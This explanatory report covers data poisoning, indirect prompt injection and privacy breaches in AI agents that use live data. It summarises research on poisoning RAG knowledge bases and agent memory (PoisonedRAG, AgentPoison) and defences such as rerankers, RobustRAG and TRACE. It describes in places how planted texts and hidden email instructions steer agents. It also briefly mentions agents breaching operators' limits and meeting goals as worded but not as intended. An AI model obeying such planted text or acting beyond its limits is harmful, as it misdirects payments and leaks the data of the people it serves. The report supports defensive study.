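# Data poisoning, adversarial attacks and privacy breaches in AI agents that use live data

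## Agents that act on live data, and the three risks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and process paperwork. Agents also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). Most agents depend on live data, meaning data they fetch while they work. This data comes from databases, web pages, files, messages or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), and other people can change it at any time.

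That dependence exposes an agent to three risks. In data poisoning, someone corrupts data that the system stores and later relies on. An adversarial input is content that someone crafts to change the model's behaviour when the model reads it. A privacy breach occurs when private data the agent can access ends up with a person who has no right to it, whether or not anyone attacked the model.

### One cycle of work

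Imagine a manufacturer that uses an agent to buy parts. The agent can query a database of suppliers, read the purchasing department's inbox, send email, create orders and pay invoices. A manager asks it to reorder 200 air filters from the cheapest approved supplier.

The surrounding software first assembles the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context initially contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the manager's request. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the database itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments. In this case, the call is a query for approved suppliers of that filter. The software runs the query under the agent's own login, adds the resulting rows to the context and runs the model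 again. The model may then request recent messages about delivery times, which the software also adds to the context. Eventually the model issues a call that changes something, adding a new order to the database and sending an email to the supplier.

The order is now a record like any other, and next month the agent may read it as purchase history. An error in this cycle can therefore become an input to later cycles.

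Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define an agent by this loop, as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output and returns the results in the next prompt. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked developers and researchers how to secure agents. The request covered only systems whose actions cause persistent changes outside the agent itself. It would include the purchasing agent, which creates orders, but not a chatbot that only answers questions.

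Stored text can enter the context by two further routes. The first is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, for those relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The purchasing agent might search old contracts this way. The software usually selects passages by comparing numerical representations of the question and each passage, so it picks passages that resemble the question, whether or not anyone has checked that they are true. The second route is agent memory, the records an agent saves from past sessions and retrieves in later ones, such as a note that a certain supplier delivers late. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts memory among the main differences between an agent and a plain language model, and warns that a document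 from a routine web search can corrupt it and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

### Instructions and data in one stream

By the time the purchasing agent places its order, the context contains text from the developer, the manager, whoever maintains the supplier records, and the suppliers who wrote the emails. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers use role tags to label passages as system prompt, user message or tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags also indicate rank, so a system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

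Models learn to respect this ranking in training, but they learn it imperfectly. Vassilev and colleagues liken the weakness of language models to the one behind SQL injection, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never executes the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the superficial likeness but thinks it dangerous, because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it has no separate slot for text that it must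 not treat as instructions. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *Architectural Separation of Instructions and Data in Language Models*, better known as *ASIDE* (2025), uses 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and some data to apply it to. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction into either part. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when that instruction appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data.

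Ye and colleagues instead examined the models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested text whose style contradicted its tag. The classifiers still classified text that sounded like a user's request mostly as user text when it was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion between roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

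These percentages are attack success rates, a term used for two measures. One is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the other is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches it within a fixed number of attempts. The two can differ greatly. If an attack works in 2% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

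Training helps models resist injected commands. In one test by Ye and colleagues, most models followed an ordinary command injected into a web page in 0 to 2% of 100 attempts, and only one small open-weight model did much worse, at 26%. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 family, are older than those now on sale. The meaning of these low rates is disputed. Ye and colleagues think that models have largely memorised familiar attacks without learning to track where text came from, and they point out that human testers still succeed nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can adapt.

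### The three risks in one purchasing agent

Suppose an attacker gets into the supplier database and replaces one supplier's bank account number with their own. The agent looks up the record as instructed, reads it correctly and pays the wrong account. Even a model that ignored every stray command would have made the same payment. This is data poisoning, which means corrupting data that a system stores and later learns from or retrieves, so that the effect persists. Here, every payment to that supplier goes to the attacker until someone corrects the record. Data poisoning can also corrupt what a model learns, as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse in 2016.

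Even if the database is intact, a supplier can send an email containing text, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the agent to give this supplier the order whatever the price. Everything else in the email may be true. The attack works only if the model treats a sentence in its data as a command. This is indirect prompt injection, an adversarial input in the form of instructions that a third party places in content the agent reads. It is "indirect" because the supplier never uses the agent. The manager uses it, and the manager's company bears the loss. Adversarial inputs also include content with no instructions, such as an altered image that a model misclassifies.

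The agent also has access to a confidential list of the prices the company has negotiated. If a rival firm obtains that list, a privacy breach has occurred, whatever the cause. An attacker may have planted an instruction to send it, which is a form of exfiltration (moving private data out of a system to an outsider). The agent may instead have attached the wrong file to a routine enquiry, or a thief may have stolen the agent's login and downloaded the list without involving the model.

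Least privilege, a principle much older than language models, means giving a program only the access its present task needs. NIST names it in the CAISI request among the established practices that organisations already apply to agents. It helps in all three cases, but not equally. An agent that never had access to the price list cannot leak it. An agent that pays suppliers needs to be able to pay them, however, so against the false account number the principle mostly restricts who may edit the record. It can do more against the hidden instruction. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier has no right to create orders or open the price list, so an agent reading a supplier's email should have no such right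 either. This rule makes a purchasing agent less convenient, since much of its appeal is that it can read an offer and act on it in one go.

### Where the division comes from

The terms "poisoning" and "adversarial inputs" come from adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn from data. NIST has been trying to standardise the field's terms since at least 2020, when its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had a draft taxonomy under review. NIST published guidelines in January 2024 and finalised a revised edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025.

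For predictive systems, which sort or score their inputs, that edition divides attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, researchers have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In a poisoning attack, an attacker interferes with training by inserting or changing examples or by tampering with the model itself. Researchers first found such attacks against security software that learned to recognise computer worms (2006) and spam (2008). In a privacy attack, an attacker queries a trained model to extract information about the model or its training data.

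The attacks threaten the properties that computer security has traditionally tried to protect, which are integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that a system does what its owner intends. Availability means that people can use it promptly and reliably. Confidentiality means that restricted information stays with those entitled to it, though Vassilev and colleagues note that their field tends to call this "privacy". In the purchasing example, a payment to the wrong account violates integrity, and a leaked price list violates confidentiality. A message that stops orders by persuading the agent that it is not allowed to use its ordering tool is an attack on availability.

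Evasion and poisoning are methods of attack, while a privacy breach is a harm that an attack can cause. Mixing the two kinds of category caused little confusion with image classifiers, because an attacker who altered a picture was not usually trying to obtain private data. But an agent reads untrusted text while holding private data, so a single email can be an adversarial input and also cause a privacy breach. Vassilev and colleagues allow for this overlap by listing some techniques more than once. Their index includes indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

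### How official schemes draw the lines

For generative AI, the March 2025 edition uses "data poisoning" only for attacks on training data. It classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as one of the integrity attacks that indirect prompt injection makes possible, and cites the PoisonedRAG experiments as an example. This is because the taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker can do. Planting a false document and planting a hidden command both require what it calls resource control, the ability to modify material that the model will take in while running.

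For defence, it makes more sense to treat false records and hidden instructions separately. Many of the mitigations that Vassilev and colleagues list for indirect prompt injection deal with commands: training models to rank sources of instructions, filtering instructions out of third-party data, and marking untrusted passages so that the model disregards orders in them. None of these would catch a false bank account number, because it contains no order.

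In the CAISI request, NIST sorts the risks into three groups. The first is adversarial attacks during training or use, including poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The second is intentionally placed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The third is models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example because the model meets its goal as worded but not as intended. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a related event called a "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without being directed to by the operator or an attacker.

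Privacy breaches are not a separate group in the CAISI request. A price list leaked through a hidden instruction falls under adversarial attacks, while one leaked because the agent attached the wrong file fits somewhat loosely under uncompromised models. Theft using a stolen login is mostly out of scope, because NIST excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as authentication faults. That exclusion is reasonable for an inquiry into what is new about agents, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a company that loses its price list this way.

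European law comes closest to naming all three risks. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be protected, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data set ("data poisoning"), tampering with pre-trained components ("model poisoning"), inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Here too, data poisoning refers only to training data. The list doesn't include a false entry in a live supplier database, though that might fall under the paragraph's general requirement that systems withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction fits the list more easily, as an input designed to make a model err.

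Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. An ordinary purchasing agent may never count as high-risk.

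NIST may change its attack categories again. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft successor to the taxonomy (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agents, gives them a separate index, and is open for comment until 18 December.

### Sorting mixed cases

Because the official schemes disagree, mixed cases need a rule. A practical one is to ask whether the harm comes from instructions, false content or access. If the harm would not have happened if the model had ignored every instruction in the data it fetched, the case is adversarial input. If the harm would still have happened, but would have been prevented if every record and document had been true, the case is poisoning. If neither change would have prevented the harm, it comes from access, because the private data could reach the wrong person without anyone deceiving the model.

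By this rule, an instruction saved in a supplier's database record is an adversarial input, even though it persists as poisoned data does. An email that tells the agent to send out the price list is also an adversarial input, and it should be labelled a privacy breach too because that is its result. The rule fits less well when an email contains no command but falsely states that the supplier has changed banks. The harm comes from the false content, so the remedy is to verify the claim. But the falsehood becomes poisoning in the full sense only once it persists in something the agent keeps consulting, for instance if the agent copies the new account number into the supplier's record.

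Chu objects to sorting by type of attack because it doesn't show a designer which component is vulnerable or how long the effect lasts. Chu instead places 116 papers on a grid of seven layers of an agent's architecture and four timescales: a single call to the model, one session, several sessions, and effects that lie dormant in training data or model weights or have no discrete attack behind them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested the two longest timescales. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the point about time is hard to dismiss. A hidden instruction in an email that the agent reads once may do the same harm on the first day as a false account number in the database, but the false number can keep doing harm for a year if it stays there that long.

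Besides the type of attack, one needs to know what the attacker controlled, how long the effect lasted, what the agent did as a result, and what would have stopped it. With the altered bank details, the attacker controlled one field of one record, the effect lasted until somebody corrected the record, and the agent sent payments to a stranger. A telephone call to the supplier before the first payment to the new account would have stopped the fraud.

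## False documents in a knowledge base: the PoisonedRAG experiments

An attacker who cannot alter a supplier's record may still add a document to the collection that an agent searches. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, and employees and suppliers routinely add files to company archives. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) tested whether a few false texts among millions could make a RAG system give an answer of the attacker's choosing. It reports success rates above 90% in most tests. Researchers have since found stronger attacks and conditions in which this one works much less well.

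### How a retriever ranks documents

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents in the knowledge base into passages. A trained neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When someone asks a question, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's, and gives the k highest-scoring passages to the language model. Many experiments set k to 5 or 10. Agents often search their saved memories in much the same way, and attacks such as AgentPoison exploit this.

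In symbols, the score of a text T for a question Q is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts. Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Suppose, with unrealistically short vectors, that a question about the delivery time of an air filter becomes (0.6, 0.8). A passage about that delivery time becomes (0.5, 0.9) and scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. A passage about parking at the warehouse becomes (0.9, 0.1) and scores only 0.62.

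If someone adds a copy of the delivery passage with "five days" changed to "five weeks", its vector will be almost the same, so it will also score about 1.02. The calculation doesn't check either passage against the supplier's real delivery time. It measures relevance, and a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that vector databases often hold little information about how far to trust each passage.

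Outdated documents can cause errors without any attacker. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that they led models to abandon answers the models had got right unaided. Ranking recent documents higher helped only modestly. In one comparison using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it reduced the rate of such errors from 61% to 56% on legal questions and from 62% to 53% on medical ones.

### What the attacker could do

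The simulated attacker in Zou and colleagues' experiments could affect the system only by adding texts to the knowledge base, normally five for each target question. The attacker could not read the knowledge base, or inspect or query the language model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker had no access to the retriever either. In the "white-box" version, the attacker had the retriever's internal parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a publicly available retriever.

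A planted text must score highly enough for the retriever to select it, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. Neither condition is enough alone. In one comparison, texts that the retriever always selected but that contained no false answer succeeded 3% of the time, and texts designed to steer the model but never selected succeeded 2% of the time.

The experiments used three standard sets of questions, each with its own knowledge base. From each set the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers, and GPT-4 invented a false answer to each. For example, the target answer to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" was Tim Cook. The retriever selected five passages per question. These are the black-box results with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model:

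| Question set | Source of the texts | Texts in the knowledge base | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | Web documents found through Bing | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Across eight language models, the success rate of black-box attacks ranged from 88% to 99%. Attackers with access to the retriever's parameters did not do consistently better. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, and they got similar rates when they checked responses by hand.

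The size of the knowledge base offered little protection, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question. When the researchers repeated the test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, black-box success rates were still between 94% and 100%. Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% caused the retriever to select a planted text, and none of the answers changed. A company that checked its system with randomly chosen questions would therefore probably miss the attack, and the false texts would continue to affect answers to the target questions until someone removed them.

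### Rerankers, single texts and newer models

Because the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, the attacker could supply everything the model read. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. In one of Zou and colleagues' own tests, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions when about a tenth of the 50 retrieved passages were false. This appears to contradict the objection, but many of the other 45 passages may not have contained the answer, so the false texts could still have outnumbered those that did.

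In a more demanding test, *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) allowed the attacker only one text. It compared five attacks on eight models, using only questions that the system had answered correctly beforehand. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded against GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, on 46% of the Natural Questions items, 46% of HotpotQA and 30% of MS MARCO. It succeeded less often against the older GPT-4o, at 33%, 44% and 25%. The most effective of the five attacks on GPT-5.5 reached 76%, 91% and 69%. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a response that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would count as a success. Even so, they give little reason to think that newer models are no longer vulnerable.

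Rerankers make a larger difference. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, which takes longer than comparing vectors but judges relevance more closely. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the retriever select 100 passages and the reranker reduce them to five. On Natural Questions with Meta's Llama 3 8B, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one reranker and 31.6% with another. The researchers had tuned both rerankers only on honest documents, so the protection was a by-product of ordinary quality improvement.

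Better-written texts often got past this defense. Against the first reranker, five texts that the researchers designed without access to it succeeded 63% of the time, and five designed with access succeeded 72.2% of the time. A single text designed with access succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

Results also depend on the subject and the scoring method. Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. Five planted passages succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%). The retriever selected planted text every time, even when there was only one passage, so the attack usually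 failed because the model did not adopt the false value. The model's tone gave users little warning of errors. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. These rates match 7 and 14 successes in 15 attempts, so the samples may have been small. Together, the 2026 results do not support a single figure for how vulnerable RAG is. PoisonedRAG's rates of over 90% describe a simple system without a reranker, where the attacker could supply every retrieved text. Other systems resist the attacks much better, but in most of these tests an attacker with a few well-written texts still succeeds often enough to be dangerous.

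### Filtering the retrieved passages

The simplest defences look for something odd about a planted text. Zou and colleagues tried removing duplicates, which had no effect because the planted texts all differed. They also measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a language model predicts a text. But a language model had written the false texts fluently, and a threshold that caught them would also have removed many genuine ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that defences often assume poisoned texts look abnormal, while attackers increasingly write texts that fit the collection.

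Newer filters combine several checks. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place three between the retriever and the model:

- A different encoder converts the retrieved passages into new vectors. The software groups these by similarity and keeps the largest group.
- A text filter looks for signs that someone wrote a passage to match a particular question.
- A language model answers the question from memory, then examines each passage separately. The software drops a passage that strongly contradicts the remembered answer, unless it shows evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

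The default combination uses the third check only when the first two disagree. With GPT-3.5 and 50 retrieved passages, it reduced the success rate of black-box attacks from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the filter's general design and wrote texts to evade it, the success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Applying the third check to every passage reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers did not test attackers who knew the filter in more detail.

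The third check has a more basic weakness because it judges documents against what the model learned in training, while people build RAG systems largely to supply facts that the training didn't cover. A model may have learned who wrote a famous song, but not the price that a manufacturer agreed with a supplier last week. The check will therefore probably help least with private or recent information, which is what business agents mainly rely on.

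A useless system can also have a low attack success rate, so that rate means little without the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean documents. In He's thesis, a defence that compared each answer with its cited evidence met the target for stopping attacks, but did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. On a clean knowledge base, it reduced accuracy by up to 74 percentage points.

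### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any one passage can affect the result, so it does not have to recognise which passages are false. An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into the model's context together, so a false one can influence how the model interprets the rest. RobustRAG instead runs the model separately on each passage, or on small groups of passages, and then combines the answers.

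Multiple-choice questions allow the simplest method of combining the answers from each passage, a majority vote. Suppose the retriever selects ten passages. Seven lead the model to the right answer, one leads to a rival answer, and two lead to neither, so the right answer wins by 7 votes to 1. An attacker does the most damage with a corrupted passage by replacing one that supports the right answer with one that supports the rival. The right answer then loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two.

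| Corrupted passages | Right answer | Rival answer | Is the result guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | No |

In general, the right answer is safe if its original lead is more than twice the number of corrupted passages, whatever those passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system. Here the lead is 6, so the guarantee covers two corrupted passages but not three, although a particular attack with three might still fail. The worst case may also be too pessimistic if the attacker can only add passages, because these push out the lowest-ranked ones, which may not have supported the right answer.

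Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so one false passage can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers, then has the model answer the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

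With one passage in ten corrupted, Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for short free-text answers. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which they can prove that the answer stays correct under any such attack. They also tested particular attacks with the same proportion of corrupted passages. On short free-text answers, PoisonedRAG and prompt injection succeeded between 37% and 97% of the time against an undefended system, but no more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG. The certified figures are lower because they also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

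Later tests broadly support the method when few passages are false. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared it with AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. The success rates of one planted PoisonedRAG text were as follows:

| Model | Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 68% | 73% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 18% | 39% | 17% |
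| Mistral-7B | AstuteRAG | 42% | 57% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 55% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | RobustRAG | 21% | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | AstuteRAG | 9% | 9% | 9% |

AstuteRAG did best with the stronger model, which presumably already knew more of the answers. RobustRAG protected both models about equally. It was weakest on HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts from several passages, which is hard for a system that reads each passage separately. Xiang and colleagues designed it for questions that a single passage can answer.

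Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that RobustRAG reduced the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%. Their attacker planted five texts per question, and on average more than four of the five passages that reached the model were false. Voting cannot recover the correct answer from mostly false passages. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that even a person could not answer reliably when malicious passages outnumber useful ones.

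Voting also depends on most of the passages being right. One person can publish the same falsehood on several websites, and each copy counts as a vote. Accurate passages can also go out of date. If a supplier raised its price yesterday, nine documents with the old price will outvote one with the new price.

### Controlling what enters the collection

Filtering and voting deal with false documents that are already in the knowledge base. The alternative is to control who can add documents and to record each document's provenance, meaning where it came from. Researchers have studied these measures much less. Of the papers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 mainly concern attacks that corrupt knowledge before retrieval, but only 4 mainly concern defences that protect the knowledge base itself.

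He's thesis includes a simple version. The software keeps a manifest, a list of approved documents, and withholds passages from any document that is not on it. In the configuration tested, this caused no measurable loss of accuracy on a clean knowledge base. Its value depends on how carefully people approve documents, because the software does not check whether a document is true. Careful approval is manageable for building rules because the government publishes the official texts and an organisation can authenticate each amendment before adding it.

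The same experiment revealed a gap in the filter. LightRAG, the software under test, also builds a graph of the people, things and rules that the documents mention, with a short description of each, but it kept no record of which document each description came from. When the researcher left a genuine amendment off the manifest, the filter withheld its passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured. The planted texts had reached the model the same way. The software therefore has to keep a record of where information came from through every step of processing, including summaries, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* also recommends. Excluding unapproved documents before the software processes them is safer still.

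Approval can't stop a trusted person who abuses their access. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as with no defence in an earlier experiment on false numerical claims. The paper's design, for knowledge bases that take in new material continuously, does not rely on provenance alone to decide whether to make a new item fully available. The resulting delay may be acceptable for contracts, but it is awkward for news or stock levels, which people want immediately.

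Provenance controls are weakest on the open web, where nobody approves the documents. An operator can restrict an agent to chosen websites, but some of the most useful sites let the public edit their pages.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, a system for finding poisoned passages in a knowledge base so that they can be removed. It starts from a question that received a wrong answer and retrieves the passages most likely to be responsible. A language model identifies the poisoned ones. The system sets these aside and searches again, since removing them lets other passages move up the ranking, and it stops when the model finds none in the top k results. This avoids searching the whole knowledge base, but someone must first notice that the answer was wrong.

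*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that tries to detect the attack before the model answers. TRACE calculates which words in each retrieved passage most influence the model's output. If the same influential words recur in several passages, it raises an alarm and reports those words, which are often the attacker's chosen answer. At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three models, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% and was slower.

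False alarms are the main difficulty. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of honest sets of passages. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets that the researchers assembled, in which at least three honest passages supported the same correct answer, because TRACE detects agreement and honest sources also agree. It is also poorly suited to attacks that use a single text, since it looks for repetition across passages. An alarm is therefore a reason for a person to examine the passages, but would be a poor basis for deleting them automatically.

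### When an agent acts on the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the target questions in advance and wrote false texts to suit them, whereas a real attacker has to guess what people will ask. The exact wording seems to matter little. When Zou and colleagues had a language model rephrase each question before the search, black-box attacks still succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time. Guessing the subject is harder, although an attacker can expect a company's agent to look up prices and payment terms. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers had targets broader than fixed questions, such as unknown future questions, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers. The reliance on chosen questions therefore weakens the evidence for defences at least as much as the evidence for attacks.

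An attack's success is harder to predict against an agent because the agent writes its own search queries and may search several times. Zou and colleagues tested a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. The black-box attack succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions items, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS MARCO, well below the rates for the basic system. *KidnapRAG* (2026) also reports that existing poisoning attacks fail to alter this kind of multi-step reasoning.

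But repeated searching also gives a false document more ways to do harm. Both *KidnapRAG* and *FORGE* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, describe how early evidence can change what an agent looks for next. One false document can then lead the agent to others. On the open web, an attacker cannot be sure an agent will find a particular page, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that research agents repeatedly use the same publicly editable sources for a given topic. An attacker can add a false claim to one of those pages instead of promoting a new one.

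The effect of a false document also depends on what the agent does with it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines security agents that read public write-ups about software vulnerabilities and act on the advice. Its tests cover 11 hacking exercises and 11 real vulnerabilities. A false document can change such an agent's behaviour directly, without a person reading an answer first.

Suppose someone adds a false contract summary to the purchasing agent's archive that overstates the price of air filters. A system that only answers questions would report that price to the manager, who might remember the real one. The agent would place the order, and the inflated price would then appear in the purchase history, where it would seem to confirm the false summary. If the agent instead stops whenever documents conflict, anyone who can add a document can halt the company's purchases, whereas a chatbot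 that declines to answer is only an inconvenience.

Voting helps less here, because an agreed price or a bank account number may appear in only one authoritative record. Designs that separate instructions from data, such as CaMeL, may restrict what the agent can do with a false price, but they can't detect that it is false. For facts like these, the agent should query the authoritative record directly instead of searching for passages that resemble the question. An attacker would then have to change that record, and far fewer people should be able to edit it than can add a file to the archive.

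## False entries in an agent's memory: AgentPoison and commercial memory seeding

Restricting who can edit the supplier database protects the purchasing agent less if the agent also keeps a memory. The agent writes that memory from what it reads, so a stranger who can email it may be able to influence what it remembers. Memory poisoning is data poisoning that targets these records.

### How one bad input becomes a lasting fault

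An agent may save the full text of an exchange, a summary, a list of extracted facts, or a successful sequence of actions to imitate later, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026). The software typically tags each entry and links it to related ones. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the entries most similar to the request, as a RAG system does with documents.

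Suppose a supplier's email falsely states that the firm has changed banks, and the purchasing agent saves the new account number as a fact. A month later, a manager asks the agent to pay that supplier. The agent retrieves the saved note and pays the wrong account, although the manager never saw the email and the supplier database is still correct. Chu notes that both the session in which the agent saves such an entry and the session in which it acts on the entry can look normal.

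Saving a claim to memory can also make it look more certain than it was. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into short facts. In every test, both turned a tentative remark that a user had been promoted to administrator into a plain statement. An agent that controlled access to a system then relied on the statement. Kwon also put differently worded versions of the claim directly into the prompts of five models. Flat statements led the models to grant unauthorised access in 47% to 81% of cases, whether or not the statement named a source, compared with 0% to 40% for "probably an admin".

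This can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, the user really had been an administrator but had lost that status in a session the agent never saw. The agent wrongly approved 69% of 16 requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same conversation as the original remark, both products updated the entry and the agent approved none. These are small, constructed scenarios, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between the two conditions.

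A false entry can also lead to more false entries, because the agent may save a record of each payment it makes. A false price can spread through the purchase history in the same way.

### AgentPoison

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) ran an early and much-cited test of memory poisoning in *AgentPoison*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference. They attacked three agents: one that plans driving manoeuvres, one that answers general-knowledge questions, and one that handles electronic health records. Each agent retrieved past examples or reference passages and used them to decide what to do.

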